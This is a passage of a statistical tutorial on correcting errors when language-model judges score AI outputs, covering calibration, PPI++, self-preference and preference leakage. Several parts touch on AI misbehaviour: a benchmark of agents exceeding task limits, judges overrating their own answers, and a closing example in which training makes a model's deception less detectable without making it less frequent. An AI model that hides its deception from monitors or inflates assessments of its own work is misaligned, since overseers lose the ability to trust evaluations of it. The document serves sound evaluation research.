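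The Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the true rate if the judge's error rates are known exactly: (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1)/0.89 = 0.001. But a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot. An estimate of 99.1% instead of 99% would roughly double the result to 0.21%, and an estimate of 98.9% would make it negative. Estimating the specificity from 1,000 harmless conversations labelled by people leaves a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, three times the failure rate. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 points would take about 110,000 labels.

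People can get a better estimate by checking the flagged conversations directly. Reviewing all 1,089 would turn up about 90 real failures and establish that at least 0.09% of the conversations failed, whatever the judge's specificity. They can then review a random sample of unflagged conversations to look for failures the judge missed. If a sample of *k* contains no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate among unflagged conversations is about 3/*k*. For a sample of 3,000, that is 0.1%, so the overall failure rate is at most about 0.19%. This takes roughly 4,100 human labels. Labeling the same number of conversations chosen at random would turn up only about four failures, which is compatible with any rate from 0.03 to 0.25%.

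A claim that a behavior is absent depends mainly on the judge's sensitivity. If a judge flags nothing in 10,000 conversations, the upper limit on the true rate is 0.03% if the judge catches every failure and 0.15% if it catches one in five. If it can't recognize this kind of failure, the result sets no upper limit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a judge that flagged no defects in one dataset, and concludes that such a result can't bound the true rate without human labels. With a sensitivity of about 20%, a reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 29 to 56%, depending on the specificity.

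A reported rate is too high when the judge raises more false alarms than it misses cases, and too low when it misses more. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports its measured rate of state-aligned responses as "at least 10.91%". Its judges missed many cases but raised false alarms on at most 3 of 200 trials. Calling the figure a minimum is reasonable at a rate near 11%, because false alarms could account for only about 1.3 points of it. If the true rate were 0.1%, the same false-alarm rate could produce nearly all of the reported cases.

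Often developers only need to show that a failure rate is below some threshold α. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) translates the threshold into the judge's terms:

$$\alpha' = (1-\text{specificity}) + J\alpha$$

In this example, we can conclude that the failure rate is below 1% only if the judge's flag rate is convincingly below 1.89%. The margin has to allow for uncertainty in both the flag rate and the judge's error rates.

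### Choosing which answers people label

The answers people label for calibration should be a random sample of the ones being evaluated. If people label only the answers that users complained about, the judge's average error on those is a poor estimate of its error on the rest. Arawjo also warns against tuning the judge on the calibration set, even by informal changes to its prompt, because the judge's measured error would then be too small. He recommends a separate set for tuning and at least 30 human labels for each condition being measured.

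The method needs at least 30 human labels to behave well, but 30 are too few for a precise estimate. In the running example, 30 human labels combined with unlimited judging would leave a margin of error of about 11 points either way. A margin of 3 points requires about 680 human labels without the judge, or 390 with it. A margin of 1 point requires about 6,100 without the judge, or 3,500 with it.

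Developers can still use the judge's scores when they draw a random sample. They can divide the answers into groups with similar scores, have people label the same fraction of each group, and average the human labels with each group weighted by its size. A yes/no judge gives two groups, so in the example people would label 152 accepted answers and 48 rejected ones. The standard error is 2.2 points, the same as with PPI++, and developers don't need to fit a correction.

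*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems whose answers cite evidence. Every item already had a human label, so the researchers could make an estimate from a quarter of the labels and compare it with the result from all of them. On the preference data, sampling without score groups gave a mean squared error 7 to 62% higher than sampling with ten groups. With ten groups, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1 to 5%, because grouping and correction mostly use the same information.

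Labelling a larger share of the answers in groups where people's verdicts vary more can help further. In the running example, labelling 120 accepted and 80 rejected answers would lower the standard error to 2.0 points. But developers have to guess beforehand where the verdicts vary, usually from the judge's confidence. When Liu and colleagues did this for the 19 systems, the change in mean squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In one of the worst cases, the judge rated a group of answers as almost certain to have good evidence, so that group received 5 labels instead of 25. People found that only 77% of those answers were supported.

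Learning the allocation from a first batch of human labels worked better for 17 of the 19 systems, but the ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88 to 94% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with equal fractions and the weighted human average. Fewer groups are better when the budget is small. With 100 labels, one of their designs had 40 groups, 30 of which got only two labels each. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library with samplers for equal and unequal fractions, and another sampler that accounts for the prices of human and AI labels.

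### What to report

For the running example, a usable report might state that people accepted 160 of 200 randomly chosen answers, that the judge labelled 5,000 more, and that PPI++ gives an estimate of 80% with a 95% interval of 75.8 to 84.2%. It would also give the judge's sensitivity (90%), specificity (80%) and *J* (0.70, with an interval of about 0.57 to 0.83). The interval for *J* is wide because only 40 of the calibration answers were unacceptable. Arawjo would also include ρ² (0.43), the effective number of human labels (341), the judge's exact version and prompt, how the human labellers were recruited, and how their disagreements were resolved.

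*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* asks evaluators to state which kinds of randomness the interval covers, such as the choice of test questions or calibration answers, or variation between repeated runs of the judge. It advises making a weaker claim when *J* is low, instead of trying other corrections until one gives a favorable result.

When the correction for a judge's errors is uncertain, evaluators can report both the uncorrected and corrected figures, as in *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment. It confirms some violations with programs and uses a judge, which flags too many runs, to review others. Suppose the programs confirm violations in 10% of runs and the judge flags 30% of the rest. The uncorrected total is 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 37%. If the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 80%, the corrected rate among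 the remaining runs is 14%, for a total of 23%. *ScopeBench* reports the confirmed violations and the uncorrected total as its main results, and the corrected figure as a check on how much the judge's errors affect the total.

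## Comparing models and conditions with machine labels

Most evaluations compare two things, such as a new model with the old one, or a model before and after a training change. The judge's errors often differ between the two sides, so a comparison is not necessarily safer than a single score. An error cancels out of the difference only if it is the same on both sides.

Suppose two models are equally good, but a judge scores one 3 points too high and the other 3 points too low. The judge's average error is zero, so a check on the pooled answers would not detect any bias, even though the scores show a 6-point difference between the models. Judging more answers would only make that difference look more certain.

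Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give the general formula. They wrote it for language models that stand in for survey respondents, but it applies equally to judges. Let *Z* be 1 for answers from one model and 0 for answers from the other, and let ε be the judge's label minus the gold label. A regression of the judge's labels on *Z* estimates the difference between the models, with

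$$\text{bias} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

In the example, half the answers come from each model, so the covariance is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points, the variance of *Z* is 0.25, and the bias is 1.5 / 0.25 = 6 points. With two groups, this ratio is the judge's average error in one group minus its average error in the other. The formula also works when *Z* is a quantity, such as the number of training steps.

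If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, it multiplies the true difference by *J*, which shrinks the difference but keeps its sign as long as *J* is positive. The judge can create a false difference or reverse a true one only if its error rates differ between the models. Suppose 80% of each model's answers are acceptable. The judge from the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, accepts 76% of the first model's answers. If the second model's bad answers are more persuasive, so that specificity falls to 60%, the judge accepts 80% of its answers, 4 points more than for the first model.

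### One calibration set for several models

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs only the judge's error rates, so developers may be tempted to measure those rates on one model and reuse them for others. If both models share the same estimates, the specificity cancels out of the comparison:

$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B}{\hat J}$$

The correction divides the raw difference by *J*. This cannot change the sign of the difference if *J* is positive, and it magnifies any false difference. In the example above, the false 4-point lead becomes 5.7 points.

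James Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that PPI++ does not solve this problem, because a version of PPI++ that is unbiased with a shared calibration set is the Rogan–Gladen formula. In one of his simulations, the true gap between two models was 5 points and the judge's *J* was 0.3 for the first model. When *J* for the second model reached 0.6, the shared correction had larger bias and lower coverage than the raw scores. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model kept coverage close to 95%.

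Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Two judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it would lead to the right choice. Fiedler took the gold labels from the answer key and used a random third of the questions for calibration. The table shows the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points.

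| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, same number of gold labels as Qwen-only calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| PPI++, twice as many gold labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

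Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. It also accepted most of the wrong answers from both models, so its *J* was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The raw difference already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction divided it by 0.38, which made it almost three times as large. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a *J* of 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma, and the shared correction gave −21.8 points.

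Some of these "errors" may be reasonable verdicts. The judges had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the answer key shows only whether the final choice was right, and a model can reach the right choice through poor reasoning.

PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead. A likely explanation is that the calibration sample was unrepresentative by chance. When the judge's labels carry so little information, PPI++ relies mostly on the gold labels. Both judges used the same calibration questions, so the agreement between their estimates is not independent evidence of a flaw in the method.

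Fiedler proposes checking two diagnostics before trusting a corrected comparison: *J* for each model, and Δ*J*, the difference between them, with a confidence interval. In biology, both were clear warning signs. With Mistral Large, Δ*J* was −0.29, and its interval of −0.46 to −0.13 excluded zero.

An interval that includes zero is not enough to make sharing safe. On maths questions, the two models were nearly tied, with a true difference of 0.3 points in Gemma's favor. The interval for Δ*J* with Mistral Large included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. When researchers calibrate on model B and apply the result to model A, the bias in model A's estimated accuracy is

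$$\frac{\theta_A\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta_A)\,\Delta q_0}{J_B}$$

where Δ*q*₁ and Δ*q*₀ are the differences in sensitivity and specificity (A minus B). In maths, both were −6 points and Gemma's accuracy was 74%, which gives a bias of about −5 points. That is enough to create a clear loser in a tie.

The formula also shows that Δ*J* can be zero even when the judge is more lenient towards one model on both good and bad answers. This happens when sensitivity is higher for that model and specificity is lower by the same amount. Something close to this happened in engineering, where Mistral Large's specificity was 64% for Gemma and 80% for Qwen, while its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma. The interval for Δ*J* included zero. Gemma's true lead was 1.2 points, but it was 9.3 in the raw scores and 20.8 after the shared correction. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore worth comparing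 separately as well.

All of these checks need gold labels for each model, which means doing much of the labeling that a shared calibration set was meant to avoid. Fiedler suggests sharing a calibration set only after the judge's error rates have proved stable across the models being compared.

### Testing the calibration on each new model

Landesberg and Narayan make this kind of check part of the evaluation itself, in a method they call causal judge evaluation. It works with a judge that gives numerical scores:

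1. Have the judge score answers from an existing model, and collect gold labels for some of them.
2. Fit a curve *f* that converts a judge score *S* into the expected gold label *Y*. The curve can rise or stay flat but never fall, and it can also take the answer's length into account.
3. Have the judge score a new model's answers, convert the scores and average them.
4. Collect 50 to 200 gold labels for the new model, and test whether the average residual, *Y* − *f*(*S*), is zero.

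The last step works because of a simple identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f(S)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y - f(S)]$$

The new model's true score is its calibrated score plus its average residual, so the calibrated score is right on average exactly when the average residual is zero. If the test rejects an average residual of zero, developers should recalibrate on the new model or not report a score for it.

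Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on the Chatbot Arena prompts from their study of importance weights, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. GPT-5 again supplied the gold labels, so the results measure agreement with GPT-5, not with people. Confidence intervals based on the judge's raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. When they calibrated the scores but ignored the error from fitting the calibration curve to limited data, the intervals contained the true value only 15 to 52% of the time. Coverage reached about 95% when they refitted the curve in every bootstrap resample and added a correction for the average residual.

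These coverage figures leave out the deliberately unhelpful model, which failed the test because the calibrated judge overrated it by 0.31. Subtracting that error would have lowered its score to about 0.48, well below the other models' scores of about 0.75, so it would still have ranked last. The raw scores also ranked 91% of model pairs correctly, compared with 94% after calibration and an adjustment for length. A judge can rank models correctly, especially when they differ widely in quality, and still be badly wrong about how good they are.

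Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 100 labels has a standard error of 0.02, and a bias of 0.03 will usually go undetected. Two models could both pass with biases of 0.03 in opposite directions, creating a false difference of 0.06. The test is good at catching large failures, but a close comparison needs an estimate of the difference with its own interval.

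### Judges that favor their own answers

A judge's errors are especially likely to differ between models when it judges its own output. In a separate test on programming problems, Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-4o mini judge its own code, and the calibrated scores were 0.065 too high.

Objective criteria don't prevent judges from favoring their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a unit test. They counted how often each judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as met. They then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

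| Judge | Following instructions | Code | Medical chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, right on 97% of criteria, but the failing code it wrongly passed was disproportionately its own. On instruction-following, 11 of the 12 judges had self-preference ratios above 1, though only two of these were statistically significant. No program was available to check the medical chat answers, so the reference was a majority vote of five models. Self-preference in medical chat shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points, while Llama 4 Maverick judged its own answers more harshly than others'.

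A high ratio can arise without favoritism. If GPT-5 fails a unit test because it has misunderstood the problem, it will probably misunderstand it again as a judge, while a weaker model's failures may be easy to spot. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing a judge's verdict on its own wrong answer with its verdict on a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty and judge quality. The cause matters less when comparing two models, because a judge will overrate a model whose misunderstandings it shares, just as it would overrate a model it favors.

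Hiding the models' names does little to stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than a panel of outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. Using a panel of judges works better. On the instruction-following task, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Self-preference was also much stronger when judges compared two answers side by side than when they marked criteria one at a time.

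Excluding a model from judging itself may not be enough, because judges can also favor other models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates this preference by having each judge score answers from several model families, but never the judge's own answers, and adjusting for answer quality.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also inflate the score of a model trained on data from a teacher model related to the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this bias preference leakage in their paper *Preference Leakage*. The trained model picks up its teacher's style, and the judge favors that style.

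Researchers measured how much a judge model favors a student model trained on its answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of a small model on each set of answers. They then compared the resulting students in pairs, with both teachers as judges. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two judges, averaged over both students. For two evenly matched students, a score of 24% means that each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins.

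The scores below are for Mistral 7B students, with data from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash in every row except the second.

| Relation between the source of the training data and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3 to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

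Leakage was not universal and was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, for instance. The score measures disagreement between judges, so it doesn't show which judge is closer to what people would say.

In alignment training, a model often labels comparisons instead of writing the answers. When Li and colleagues had the teachers choose between two existing answers and trained the students with DPO, the leakage score fell to 5.2%. At that score, a student no better than its rival would still win about 52.6% of the time, which could be mistaken for a small improvement.

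The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers. But a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time, so the answers did contain detectable traces of the teachers. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Li and colleagues also used human labels to test remedies, on pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose that model's answer than wrongly chose the other one. The gap was 17.8 points with an ordinary prompt and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set lowered it to 7.3.

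A developer can check for leakage by repeating an evaluation with a judge from a model family that wasn't used to produce the training data. If the gain shrinks a lot, the original figure is suspect. If the gain stays the same, some doubt remains, because models from different developers also share errors.

### When machine labels become research data

Social scientists face the same problem when they use language models to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. Many of their studies also have human labels for every text, so researchers can see how often the machine labels would have changed the conclusion.

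*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger et al., 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's. It counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels and the human labels disagreed about whether an effect was significant or about its direction. Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from small models for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones.

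The risk was highest, approaching 70%, for *p*-values close to 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of those conclusions would probably also have changed with a second set of human labels, so the models probably don't account for all of the 31%. Of the variation in risk that the researchers could explain, label accuracy accounted for only 8% and the choice of prompt for less than 1%.

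Even when prompts have a small effect on average, a researcher can deliberately select the ones that give a desired result. By choosing among the models and a handful of prompts, a dishonest researcher could have found a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and reversed the direction of 68% of the true effects. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the wording, context or model shifted the share of texts with a given label by 12 to 85 percentage points in some tasks.

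Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show that similar accuracy doesn't make two models interchangeable. Models that scored above 60% on a broad knowledge test disagreed on 16 to 38% of the questions. In a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils, the estimated effect on essay quality was 0.44 using human grades, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 when eight models graded the same essays. The model whose grades agreed best with the human grades did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

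In the second example, the original study used human labels and found that Russian state television coverage credited officials with good economic news more than it blamed them for bad news. Two of the eight models gave the opposite result.

A simulation in the same paper shows why accuracy is a poor guide. It has 10,000 patient records, half from patients taking a new drug, and the drug's true effect on the log-odds of a side effect is 1.0.

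| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the drug, 1% without | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the drug, 30% without | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller gives the best estimate, because its errors don't depend on who took the drug.

### Correcting a regression

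Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning (DSL) both correct a regression with a random sample of human labels. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, describe the formula that the two methods share. If *g* is the machine's prediction for a text, *Y* the human label and π the chance that a person labels that text, the method replaces the label with

$$\tilde Y = g + \frac{S}{\pi}\,(Y - g)$$

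where *S* is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise. The corrected labels that Pham and colleagues used for image pairs have the same form. Averaged over the random choice of texts, the corrected value equals the human label, however the machine's errors relate to the condition under study. An ordinary regression on the corrected values then estimates the right effect. The two methods differ in how they get *g*. Prediction-powered inference uses the machine's output directly, whereas DSL trains a small model to predict the human label from that output and the other variables.

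Wang and Li tested both on three datasets with three recent models. Keeping the model's probability for each category, instead of just its top choice, lowered the error of the corrected estimates in all nine combinations, by 3 to 21% with prediction-powered inference and by 1 to 4% with DSL. DSL with probabilities also gave lower error than the human labels alone in all nine.

On protest-event data, however, the uncorrected estimates had a smaller typical error than the corrected ones for all three models, because the machine labels' bias was small and the correction added noise from its 450 human labels. A researcher who has only the machine labels can't tell whether their bias is small.

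The added noise also makes real effects harder to find. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections reduced false positives to the intended rate but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels alone, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when they mixed human and machine labels without a correction.

Sometimes the machine label defines the groups being compared instead of the outcome. For example, *RAW* (2026) studies the effects of refusals in real conversations with chatbots, and a judge decides which replies count as refusals. It repeats the analysis with a second, independent judge. It also calculates how much mislabelling related to the outcome would reverse each result, and compares this with how often the two judges disagree.

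*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends that people check samples of both flagged and unflagged items without knowing the outcomes. In the paper's application, correcting the label's misses removed all of the bias, and correcting its false alarms removed none.

### An example: did training reduce deception?

Suppose a developer changes a model's training to make it less deceptive, and a judge reviews 5,000 answers from the old model and 5,000 from the new one. The new model actually deceives as often as the old one, but less obviously.

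| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are deceptive | 20% | 20% |
| Deceptive answers that the judge flags | 90% | 60% |
| Honest answers that the judge flags | 5% | 5% |
| All answers that the judge flags | 22% | 16% |
| Judge's average error (points) | +2 | −4 |

The judge's labels show a drop of 6 points, with a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 7.5. The regression formula also gives a bias of −6 points (−4 − 2). Applying the old model's calibration (*J* = 0.85) to both models would increase the apparent drop to 7.1 points.

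This pattern is especially likely if the same judge, or a related model, supplied the reward during training. The judge's labels will instead understate a real improvement if training makes the remaining deception easier to spot.

To correct the comparison, people could label 300 other randomly chosen answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them. They would typically find 60 deceptive answers in each set, and the judge would have flagged 54 of the old model's and 36 of the new model's. Δ*J* would be about 0.30, give or take 0.15, a clear warning. PPI++, calibrated separately for each model, would estimate a difference of zero, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points. That would rule out the 6-point drop but not a 3-point drop. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 750 human labels for each model.

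Using the same prompts for both models makes the comparison more precise, because some prompts tend to elicit deception from any model. If the human labels for the two models' answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, sharing prompts would reduce the standard error of a comparison based on human labels alone by about 30%.

Even a precise result would describe only these two trained models, since another random seed might produce a more or less deceptive model. To claim that the training change itself reduces deception, the developer would have to train several models with the change and several without it, then compare the difference with the variation between runs.
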